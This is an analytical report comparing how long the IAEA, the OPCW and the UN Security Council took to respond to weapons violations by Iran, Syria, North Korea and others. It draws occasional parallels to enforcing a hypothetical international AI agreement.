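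In the same resolution the Board found that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence, much as it had in 2005. It put off deciding the "timing and content" of its report to the Council. In a joint statement the day before, the United States and the three European governments had described this as a final opportunity for Iran to cooperate. The Board also endorsed the talks that American and Iranian negotiators were holding.

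### From the finding to the referral, 2025–26

Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant. The Agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day and the inspectors cancelled the visit. The United States joined the attacks on 21 June. The Congressional Research Service reports that a year later the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

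| Date | Event | Days from finding |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Board finds non-compliance | 0 |
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iran | 1 |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran adopts a law suspending cooperation with the Agency | 20 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran ends an agreement on resuming inspections | 161 |
| 28 February 2026 | United States and Israel begin a new war against Iran | 261 |
| 10 June 2026 | Board regrets 12 months of continued non-compliance | 363 |
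| 9 September 2026 | Board refers the case | 454 |
| 17 September 2026 | Russia and China veto an extension for the sanctions experts | 462 |
| 27 October 2026 | Council meets on Iran's nuclear programme | 502 |
| 7 December 2026 | Council meets again | 543 |

By the end of June 2025 the Agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. They later returned to some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but Iran kept them out of the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted a new resolution demanding information and access. After the war began in February 2026, the Agency stopped almost all its work in Iran.

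The Agency thereby lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the Agency believes more than 200 kilograms of it remain at one site but cannot check. The attacks interrupted Iran's enrichment but also left inspectors unable to say where the enriched uranium was. In March 2026 the head of American intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

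Meanwhile the Board kept postponing the referral. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the United States, lists postponements in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The four governments said that each time the Board wanted to give Iran a chance to change course. Referral was also unlikely to achieve much, because Russia and China would probably block any new measures and the three European governments had already used snapback to restore the Council's old sanctions in September 2025.

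Diplomacy may account for the last few months. On 17 June 2026, a week after the Board's June resolution, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in Islamabad meant to produce a nuclear agreement within 60 days. France told the Council in July that the memorandum was already in trouble because Iran had attacked shipping and several neighbouring states, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. The deadline passed in mid-August without an agreement, and the Board made the referral just over three weeks later.

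The Board voted 23 to three on 9 September, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight abstentions. Another government could not vote because it had not paid its dues, diplomats told the Associated Press (*UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, ABC News, 2026). The Board asked Grossi to send the Council its new resolution, the two June resolutions and his latest report.

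Iran's referral to the Security Council came 454 days after the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first bombs fell. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed sites. That date would make the delay only 91 days. But the Board made no new finding in June 2026. Its resolution that month, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), "recalls" the finding of 12 June 2025 and regrets that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance "over the past 12 months".

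### The legal dispute over the referral

The four Western governments argued that the Agency's Statute required the Board to report non-compliance to the Council, and that the Board had put off this duty for more than a year. The Statute's wording, "shall report", supports them. But if the Board can postpone reporting five times, the duty is hard to distinguish from a choice, and the four governments had themselves favoured the delay in June 2025.

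Iran's foreign ministry said there was nothing to refer. According to IntelliNews, its spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran had never been in non-compliance and that the supposed violations resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. He added that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. That is correct but has no legal effect, because the resolution won a large majority of the votes cast. The attacks also cannot explain the original finding, which concerned Iran's conduct between 2019 and May 2025.

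Iran's case for refusing access is harder to dismiss for the bombed sites. Its ambassador to the Agency said that safe access to them was "materially impossible", and Iran argues that its safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. One of the governments demanding access in 2026 had itself bombed the sites. Iran can also cite the Agency's own members, since IAEA (2025) quotes two older General Conference resolutions declaring that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and the Agency's Statute.

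The Western governments replied that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They added, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the Agency knew of no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors away and could send them back at short notice. Safety concerns also cannot explain why Iran gave no written account of its uranium. The Agency had asked for a special report on the material at the damaged sites, which Iran could have written without admitting inspectors. Iran disputed that the agreement required such a report.

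On the day of the referral, Russia, China and Iran jointly declared that it lacked a legal basis and would politicise a technical matter. In the Council, Russia and China argue instead that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. They say the old sanctions never came back, the Secretary-General has no mandate to report on them, and the Council has no agenda item under which to meet. Britain, France and the United States answer that snapback restored the sanctions before 18 October and kept Resolution 2231 in force.

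This second objection seems to have little bearing on the referral. The Board reported Iran under the Agency's Statute, which does not depend on Resolution 2231, and the Charter lets the Council examine any threat to the peace. Even if Russia and China are right about the resolution, the Council could have opened a new item on Iran, though the two countries could still have vetoed any measure proposed under it.

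### The case in the Council

The dispute over Resolution 2231 had slowed the Council's work for months before the referral arrived. Russia and China tried to block meetings on Iran in June and July 2026 and lost both procedural votes by 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. At the June meeting, Liberia's representative warned that arguing over procedure instead of acting was harmful, according to the United Nations.

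The quarrel also delayed unrelated business. By mid-August the Council had still not agreed on who would chair its committees for 2026 (Massoud 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The committee meant to oversee the restored sanctions on Iran had neither a chair nor experts. The day after the referral, Russia and China opposed a push to revive it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

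On 17 September, eight days after the referral, the Security Council voted on a US draft resolution to extend the experts' mandate by a year. Eleven members voted for it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. The veto did not stop any existing monitoring, because the Council had never approved the experts the Secretary-General had proposed a year earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). Russia and China were very unlikely to accept new sanctions, given that they vetoed a draft that would have imposed no new penalties.

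Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft had no legal basis because restoring sanctions had been illegal. The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, accused both governments of hiding their own dealings with Iran from the experts. China gave its reasons at greater length in the General Assembly on 1 October. It blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and on two rounds of attacks on Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Since 2022 the Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, and it met that deadline here, but the Council has no deadline for responding to a referral.

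The Security Council met on Iran's nuclear programme on 27 October, 48 days after the referral. In 1991 it took the same time to go from clear evidence against Iraq to a binding resolution. This time, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi asked Iran to admit his inspectors immediately. *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reported that Russia denied the meeting was legal.

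The Council met again on 7 December to discuss the Secretary-General's latest report on Resolution 2231, which also covered the Agency's recent work in Iran, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026) reported that Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, called the meeting an abuse of the Council's authority and thanked Russia and China for opposing it. By then 89 days had passed since the referral, whereas in 2006 the Council agreed on a presidential statement 53 days after the referral.

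## How long did it take with Syria?

The Board of Governors referred Syria to the Security Council in June 2011, and the Council never adopted a measure in response. The Board closed the case on 9 September 2026, the same day it referred Iran to the Council. The Council acted faster on Syria's chemical weapons, adopting a binding resolution in 2013, 37 days after a sarin attack near Damascus. Investigators later blamed the Syrian government for several more chemical attacks, but the Council imposed no sanctions for any of them.

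### The Ghouta attack, 2013

Syria publicly admitted in July 2012 that it had chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Syrian Chemical Weapons Activity, 2012-2022*. It had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so owning them broke no treaty it belonged to, but using them would violate the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids chemical warfare and which Syria had joined in 1968.

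The Council was already deadlocked over Syria's civil war. That same month Russia and China vetoed a draft that threatened sanctions if the violence continued, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012). The first reported chemical attack took place in Homs in late December 2012, according to NTI's *Syria Chemical Overview*. By the end of 2013, governments had sent the UN Secretary-General 16 allegations. The United Nations reported that December that its mission had chosen seven to investigate, the earliest from Khan al-Asal on 19 March 2013. None of the attacks alleged before August 2013 led to a resolution.

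The mission reached Damascus on 18 August, 152 days after the Khan al-Asal attack, to look into that case and two others. Three days later, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs. Estimates of the death toll range from 281 to 1,729. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the mission to investigate Ghouta first.

The team could work only during daily five-hour ceasefires, and a sniper fired on its convoy during the first visit. In seven and a half hours on the ground, it took statements from more than fifty survivors and medical workers and collected 30 environmental samples. It also took blood, urine and hair samples from 34 patients. The United Nations (2013) published the results on 16 September, 26 days after the attack, and reported "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets had delivered sarin.

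The investigators who made this finding worked for the Secretary-General, not the OPCW, because Syria was still outside the convention. They acted under an authority that the General Assembly had given that office in 1987. The OPCW lent experts and its designated laboratories analysed the samples, while the World Health Organization helped with the medical evidence. The mission established that sarin had been used but did not name the attacker.

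The diplomacy began before the mission reported. The United States was threatening air strikes, a year after President Obama had called chemical attacks a "red line". On 9 September the US Secretary of State, John Kerry, told a journalist that Syria could avert the strikes by giving up all its chemical weapons within a week, but said it would not do so. Hours later Russia proposed that Syria do roughly that. On 14 September, two days before the mission reported, Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, agreed on a framework for eliminating the weapons, and Syria joined the convention. According to a comment published with the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), disarmament was the only way Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid punitive strikes.

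The remaining steps took 13 days. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that meets between the annual conferences, adopted a timetable for destroying the weapons. That evening the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, its first on Syria in 17 months. The two powers had already settled the main points in Geneva, and Guatemala's foreign minister told the Council he would have preferred a greater role in drafting the text.

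The Council acted 37 days after the attack and 11 days after the mission's report. The longer figure is the better measure, because evidence of a mass poisoning was available within hours. It would also be fair to start the count earlier, at 192 days from the Khan al-Asal attack or 106 from mid-June, when the United States said it had concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin on a small scale. But those earlier attacks killed far fewer people, and the UN mission had not yet been able to examine the sites.

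### What Resolution 2118 required

Resolution 2118 was binding although the Council did not adopt it under Chapter VII. The Council cited Article 25 of the Charter, which obliges members to carry out its decisions, and "decided" that Syria must give up its chemical weapons, admit inspectors to any site and keep to the OPCW's timetable. Inspections had to begin by 1 October, and Syria had to eliminate the whole arsenal by the middle of 2014. The Council also banned all states from obtaining chemical weapons or related equipment from Syria. It froze no assets and imposed no travel bans, so the resolution would not qualify as a response under a stricter test limited to the usual kinds of sanctions.

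In the resolution, the Council "decides" to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria fails to comply or if anyone uses chemical weapons there. The Council named neither the measures nor the body that would establish a violation, so the threat was less automatic than the wording suggests. Lavrov insisted that violations must be "100 per cent proven", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013), while the French foreign minister said the Council itself would judge Syria's conduct.

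The OPCW's Executive Council committed to meet within 24 hours if the organisation's head reported that Syria was late or uncooperative, and to consider whether to inform the Security Council. The Security Council promised only to consider such reports "promptly".

The agreement removed a large arsenal. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared, and of all the declared chemicals that other countries took out of Syria in 2014. But the declaration was incomplete. By May 2026 inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 questions raised about it since 2014, and they had information on more than 100 further sites that might have been involved in the weapons programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). That month they found dozens of undeclared munitions. Under a similar AI agreement,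 a state could secretly keep a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, far more easily than Syria kept undeclared munitions.

### Chlorine and the vetoes, 2014–17

Syria still had chlorine, which has many lawful uses, such as treating water, but is illegal to use as a weapon under the convention. In April 2014 reports emerged of helicopters dropping chlorine on opposition towns, and the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission. The mission could establish whether an attack had involved a toxic chemical, but it had no mandate to identify the attacker.

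On 6 March 2015, nearly a year after those reports, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2209. It condemned the use of chlorine as a weapon and repeated its threat of Chapter VII measures, but imposed none. Five months later, the Council adopted Resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible.

The new body made its first attributions on 24 August 2016, in the third of the seven reports listed by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The body blamed government forces for two chlorine attacks, in April 2014 and March 2015, and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack. In October it blamed the government for a third chlorine attack. The first attributions came 28 months after the earliest of these attacks.

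The Security Council now had findings from a body it had created, on conduct it had promised in 2013 to punish. France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed blacklisting Syrian officers and organisations and banning helicopter sales to the government. Russia and China vetoed the draft on 28 February 2017, 188 days after the first attribution. The 2013 promise did not prevent the vetoes, because the Council still had to vote on each specific measure.

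On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed at least 89 people. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days later without asking the Council. Russia vetoed a draft resolution that condemned the attack and demanded that Syria cooperate with the investigation. On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension of the joint body's mandate, two days before the body blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun. Two further Russian vetoes in November ended the body.

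Russia and Syria repeatedly denied that government forces had used chemical weapons, and Russia called the joint body's methods unsound. Some of the criticism had a factual basis, since the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun. On 16 November Russia voted for Bolivia's rival draft, which would have renewed the mandate with changed methods, but the draft won only four votes. The Council adopted neither text, so it had no way of its own to settle the disagreement.

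### The OPCW's own penalty, 2018–26

The OPCW's member states could replace the lost body because their conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 they gave the organisation the power to identify attackers itself, and it formed an Investigation and Identification Team.

| Date | Event | Days from first attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2016 | Joint body first blames the Syrian government | 0 |
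| 28 February 2017 | Russia and China veto sanctions | 188 |
| 17 November 2017 | Last veto ends the joint body | 450 |
| 27 June 2018 | OPCW members agree to identify attackers themselves | 672 |
| 8 April 2020 | OPCW team issues its first report | 1,323 |
| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council gives Syria 90 days to comply | 1,415 |
| 21 April 2021 | OPCW conference suspends Syria's voting rights | 1,701 |
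| 9 July 2026 | OPCW Executive Council restores them | 3,606 |

In its first report, the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Three months after the report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used there, declare everything it still had and settle the open questions about its original declaration. Syria completed none of these steps in time, and the conference suspended its voting rights and some other privileges the following April.

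The OPCW therefore imposed its own penalty 1,701 days, or about four years and eight months, after investigators first named the Syrian government. In that time, the government had faced no penalty from either organisation. The penalty came 378 days after the first report by the OPCW's own team, including the 90-day deadline. That delay is a better guide to how fast the OPCW's procedure runs once it has an attribution of its own.

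L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the suspension of Syria's voting rights as largely symbolic, though it also sent a political signal. Syria did not meet the July 2020 demands while Assad ruled. The conference's November 2023 call for collective measures did not lead to Council sanctions either.

The dispute eased only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government began to cooperate. The terms of the suspension required Syria to complete all three steps before it regained its rights, and by late May 2026 it had completed none of them. But in November 2025 the conference had allowed the Executive Council to restore the rights based on whatever progress Syria had made. The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, adopting a draft that 66 states had co-sponsored, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign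 Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

At a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Russia's representative accused the OPCW's staff of politicising the case and dragging it out for more than ten years. The discoveries since Assad's fall make that accusation hard to believe. The American representative told the same meeting that inspectors were watching Syria destroy empty bombs and rockets similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta. Assad's government had not declared the munitions being destroyed.

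Evidence has also been lost during the delay. In August 2025 former Syrian weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo. When the inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, even though the Syrian government was cooperating. Syrian officials said the cylinders had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard a month earlier. Some attributions have also taken longer than the first ones. According to the OPCW's monthly report for February 2026, its team had just blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack in October 2016, more than nine years earlier.

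### The destroyed reactor, 2007–26

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria that it said was a secret nuclear reactor close to completion. The IAEA had not known about the site. The United States first briefed the agency in April 2008, according to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Inspectors visited that June and found particles of processed uranium, but Syria then refused to discuss the site substantively or allow further access.

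The investigation lasted three years. The Agency could have demanded a special inspection, as it had in North Korea in 1993, but its head, Yukiya Amano, never did. Olli Heinonen, who led the investigation until 2010, thought this was a mistake and told Crail that the case would have been clearer if the Agency had used all its powers. Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, said that the referral would have had more substance if Syria had refused such an inspection.

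On 24 May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Sixteen days later the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred the case in a single resolution, published as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Only 17 of the Board's 35 members voted for the resolution, while six voted against, 11 abstained and one was absent.

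Some of those who abstained considered "very likely" too weak a basis for a finding. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, reports that the Agency's technical experts were virtually certain and that its lawyers had added "very likely" out of caution. He sees many developing countries' distrust of the Agency's staff as a deeper problem. An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty if its evidence came mainly from one government's intelligence services and the accused state kept inspectors out.

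Russia and China voted against the referral. Russia argued that the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat" to international peace. Hibbs adds that even some supporters of the resolution doubted that a destroyed building posed such a threat. He also links Russia's vote to its good relations with the Syrian government and its anger over NATO's intervention in Libya. On 17 June, eight days after the vote, he predicted that the Security Council would not act.

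The Secretary-General passed the Board's resolution to the Council on 16 June, and an Agency official briefed its members behind closed doors on 14 July, 35 days after the referral. Security Council Report had expected little to come of the meeting because of Russian and Chinese opposition (*Briefing by the IAEA*, 2011). The Council took no action then and adopted no measure on the reactor in the next fifteen years.

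Later findings weakened Russia's argument in one respect. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that after Assad's fall, the Agency found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in Syria, most of it in fuel rods. The Agency also concluded that Syria had made the reactor's fuel itself. The air strike had destroyed the reactor but left a large stock of undeclared nuclear material. Natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb without enrichment or a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium, so the immediate danger was probably small. But nobody on the Council could have known that in 2011, because inspectors had no access.

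The Board closed the case by consensus 5,571 days after the referral. The British statement, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), called for further work on where the material came from.

### How to count a response that never came

The reactor case has no response delay to measure, so it is hard to include in an average. But leaving out such cases makes the Council look faster than it was, because they are the ones in which it did least.

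The effect is visible in the time from a referral to the Council's first binding measure, which was 28 days for Iraq in 1991 and 177 days for Iran in 2006. For North Korea it was 4,944 days, if we count the country once, from the Board's decision in 1993, and take the sanctions of 2006 as the first clearly binding measure. The mean of the three is 1,716 days. Adding Syria raises the mean to 2,680 days if we treat the day the Board closed the case, 5,571 days after the referral, as the day the Council acted. But the Council never acted on Syria, so there is no correct number of days to include.

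Syria's case is closed, so it should count as a failure to respond, however long a period one allows. Iran's second referral should be treated differently because the Council could still adopt a measure. As of 7 December 2026, it had gone 89 days without doing so. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning the delay is at least 89 days but its final length is unknown.

A more useful summary is the share of referrals that the Council answered within a given time, which can be compared directly with the time remaining in an AI case. The Council adopted a binding measure within 60 days of referral in one of these five cases (Iraq), and within 180 days in two of four (Iraq, and Iran in 2006). Iran's second referral is left out of the 180-day count until 8 March 2027, unless the Council acts sooner. With so few cases, a single decision would change either share considerably.

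Ghouta is missing from these figures because no treaty body referred it to the Council. If the count starts from the evidence instead, Ghouta becomes the second case, after Iraq, in which the Council responded within 60 days. The later chemical attacks would then need a separate entry as a violation the Council never punished. Counting all of Syria's chemical attacks as one case with a 37-day delay would hide the years in which investigators named the attacker and the Council imposed no sanctions.

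## When has the Council acted within days, and why is it usually slower?

The Security Council has imposed sanctions within a week of a crisis, but its fastest binding response to a treaty body's referral took 28 days. The table lists the cases described so far and adds Romania and Libya, which admitted their own violations. The last column gives the days from evidence to finding, from finding to referral, and from referral to the first binding measure.

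| Case | Evidence | Finding | Referral | First Council text after referral | First binding measure | Days in each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 28 June 1991 | 18 July 1991 | 18 July 1991 | 15 August 1991 | 15 August 1991 | 20; 0; 28 |
| Romania | 29 April 1992 | 17 June 1992 | 17 June 1992 | None | None needed | 49; 0; – |
| North Korea, 1993 | Summer 1992 | 1 April 1993 | 1 April 1993 | 8 April 1993 | 14 October 2006 | about 270; 0; 4,944 |
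| North Korea, 2003 | October 2002 | 12 February 2003 | 12 February 2003 | 15 July 2006 | 14 October 2006 | about 120; 0; 1,340 |
| Iran, 2003–06 | February 2003 | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 29 March 2006 | 31 July 2006 | about 940; 133; 177 |
| Libya | 19 December 2003 | 10 March 2004 | 10 March 2004 | 22 April 2004 | None needed | 82; 0; – |
| Syria, reactor | September 2007 | 9 June 2011 | 9 June 2011 | None | None | about 1,370; 0; never |
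| Syria, Ghouta attack | 21 August 2013 | 16 September 2013 (UN mission) | None | 27 September 2013 | 27 September 2013 | 26 to the mission's report, then 11 |
| Syria, later chemical attacks | April 2014 | 24 August 2016 (joint body) | None | 6 March 2015 | None | about 860; –; never |
| Iran, 2019–26 | November 2019 | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | None by 7 December 2026 | None by 7 December 2026 | about 2,040; 454; at least 89 |

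Where no treaty body made a referral, the fifth column gives the Council's first text on the violation. The two North Korean rows end in the same resolution, so they count as one response. The table leaves out a possible Council statement for 2003 because accounts of it conflict.

Except in the two Iranian cases, the Board referred each case to the Council on the day of its finding. Most of the variation therefore comes from how long the Board took to reach a finding and how long the Council took to act on it.

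### Crises the Council answered at once

Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait in the early hours of 2 August 1990. The Council met that night in New York and adopted Resolution 660 the same day, demanding that Iraq withdraw. Four days later, in Resolution 661, it banned almost all trade with Iraq. The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main arms supplier and had a friendship treaty with it, but it voted for both resolutions.

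The Council condemned the attacks of 11 September 2001 the next day in Resolution 1368, which placed no new duties on states. On 28 September, 17 days after the attacks, it adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to freeze terrorists' assets, make financing terrorism a crime and deny terrorists safe haven. It was unusual for the Council to write general rules for the whole world.

In Libya, security forces began firing on protesters in mid-February 2011. On 26 February, 11 days after the first protests in Benghazi, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1970, which imposed an arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes, and referred the situation to the International Criminal Court. By then, Libya's diplomats at the United Nations had turned against their leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and were asking the Council to act.

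The Council did not wait for inspectors in any of these crises. Everyone could see what had happened, and no permanent member wanted to defend those responsible.

### North Korea's nuclear tests

North Korea's nuclear tests are the nearest equivalent among weapons cases. Seismometers detect an underground nuclear explosion within minutes, and North Korea announced each test itself. The table uses local dates from UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on DPR Korea after its claimed nuclear test* for 2006, Security Council Report's *S/RES/2094* for 2013 and Security Council Report's *Chronology of Events* for 2016.

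| Test | Resolution | Adopted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 14 October 2006 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 12 June 2009 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 7 March 2013 | 23 |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 2 March 2016 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 30 November 2016 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 11 September 2017 | 8 |

(The Council dates the last test 2 September, as it still was in New York, which would make the delay nine days.)

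After 2006 the Council was only amending existing sanctions, yet each of its next four responses took longer than the one before. A likely reason is that the easy measures came first, and each new round cost North Korea's trading partners more, above all China. In 2009 the sponsors added cargo inspections. China's delegate called these "complex and sensitive" and asked governments to act prudently, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Acting Unanimously, Condemns in Strongest Terms Democratic People's Republic* (2009). In early 2016 the United States and its allies wanted sanctions that reached beyond the weapons programmes. China was reluctant, the Macau Daily Times reported.

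The slowest response, Resolution 2321, capped North Korea's coal exports. Mutalov puts those exports at $1.2 billion in 2016, about 40 percent of export revenue. The cap meant China would have to cut its coal purchases by more than half. 38 North's *Recycling the Playbook* (2016) describes the long negotiation as a sign that China disliked sanctions as much as ever, even after a fifth test. When the Council voted, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told its members that they had taken "longer than ever before" to respond to a North Korean test (UN Security Council, 2016).

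The 2017 response does not fit this pattern. In eight days the Council agreed to ban North Korean textile exports, cap the country's imports of refined petroleum and stop most new work permits for its citizens abroad. North Korea said it had tested a hydrogen bomb, which increased the danger for everyone. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, also warned, "we will act to stop it ourselves", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). China and Russia may have preferred passing a resolution quickly to letting the United States act alone, as Russia had over Syria in 2013. The United States also gave up its demand for a complete oil embargo.

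The run of agreed sanctions on North Korea ended in 2022. North Korea tested an intercontinental missile on 24 March, and the next day the United States announced a draft resolution. It negotiated only with China until 12 April, when it showed the text to the other members. Security Council Report (2022) describes four revised drafts after that, although China and Russia had apparently refused to support the resolution in the first round of talks. Both vetoed the fifth draft on 26 May, 63 days after the test.

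On 28 March 2024 Russia also vetoed a further term for the experts who monitored the sanctions. Mutalov notes that the experts had recorded extensive Russian dealings with North Korea. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for DPRK (North Korea)* lists Council briefings since then, including one in April 2026, but the Council has not tightened the sanctions.

### When a state reports itself

In 1992 Romania's new government discovered that the Ceaușescu dictatorship had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in December 1985. It reported this to the Agency on 29 April and asked for a special inspection. Inspectors confirmed the account in early May. On 17 June, 49 days after the admission, the Board said it was satisfied that Romania had corrected the violation and asked Blix to inform the Council. In his letter, published in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*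 (1992), Blix described the report as "for information purposes".

Nobody on the Board had any reason to defend the violator, since the violator's own successors had made the accusation. According to Findlay, ElBaradei later wrote that the successors wanted to discredit the former president further.

Libya's violations were far more serious. It had worked on uranium enrichment for more than a decade and obtained designs for a nuclear weapon. On 19 December 2003 it announced that it would give up its programmes, and the Council's members welcomed this in a press statement four days later. The Board made its finding and referral on 10 March 2004, 82 days after the announcement. ElBaradei wrote to the United Nations the next day, and Annan forwarded his message to the Council at once (Annan, *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*, 2004). The Council responded with a presidential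 statement on 22 April (UN Security Council, *Statement by the President of the Security Council*, 2004).

The 82-day count excludes some months in which the British and American governments already knew of the violation. Their specialists had visited more than ten Libyan sites before the announcement, without the Agency's knowledge. According to Findlay, ElBaradei berated the two countries' intelligence officers for this. He then had to stop them from removing the equipment before his inspectors had examined it, and they settled that dispute only on 19 January.

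A state that admits a violation is not always referred to the Security Council. South Korea told the Agency in August 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium without declaring it. It lobbied hard in Washington against being reported, and at the Board's November meeting the American ambassador argued that the violation did not merit a report. The Board closed its discussion without a finding. Goldschmidt thought South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and blamed the outcome partly on politics. A permanent member can evidently protect a friend at the Board, where it has no veto, and so avoid having to use its veto in the Council.

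### How much of the delay is procedure?

The United States and China spent 50 of the 56 days before Resolution 2270 negotiating. The Council's members had met on 6 January 2016, the day of the test, condemned it and promised to start on new sanctions immediately. The other 13 members first discussed the draft on 25 February, six days before the vote, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2016). Russia used one of those six days for a 24-hour review of the text, a formality it had the right to invoke.

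By this count, formal procedure took one of the 56 days. Some of the remaining time was necessary because the resolution was long and technical and diplomats needed instructions from their capitals. But the members agreed on an equally complicated text in eight days in September 2017, so bargaining probably took most of the 50 days. The two countries followed the same practice later in 2016, when they settled the text of Resolution 2321 between themselves before sharing it (Security Council Report, *Vote on New DPRK Sanctions Resolution and Briefing on DPRK Sanctions Committee*, 2016).

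The Board also loses time because it meets regularly only in March, June, September and near the end of the year. It made its findings on Romania, Libya and Syria, and both findings on Iran, in those months. Romania's inspection ended in early May, so the case probably waited for the June meeting. The Board held special meetings on Iraq in July 1991 and on North Korea in April 1993 and February 2003 instead of waiting for a regular one.

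Notifying the Council can itself take weeks. The Agency's letter on Libya left Vienna a day after the Board's decision, but its letter on Romania, which nobody treated as urgent, left after 15 days and took eight more to reach the Council's members.

Establishing the facts also takes time, and governments cannot shorten it simply by deciding to. The UN mission needed 26 days after the Ghouta attack. In Libya, where the government cooperated fully, inspectors needed about two months before ElBaradei could give the Board an initial assessment. A well-prepared Council might cut weeks of bargaining to a few days, but it would still have to wait for the inspectors or act without them.

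### Which explanation fits?

Doubt about the evidence explains much of the delay before a finding. The Board took 20 days to reach one on Iraq, where inspectors had photographs, and almost four years on Syria's destroyed reactor. Doubt explains much less of the delay after a finding. North Korea left the NPT openly in 2003, and the Council still took more than three years to act. Russia and China vetoed penalties for Syria even after the Council's own investigators had named the attacker, whereas the Council acted on the Ghouta attack without establishing who was responsible.

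Negotiations were under way during most of the long delays over Iran and North Korea. It is hard to say how often the talks were the real reason for waiting and how often they hid an unwillingness to act. When the permanent members bargained with the violator, they had a reason to put off a vote, but over Ghouta, Russia and the United States negotiated the remedy with each other, and the Council could adopt the result within two weeks.

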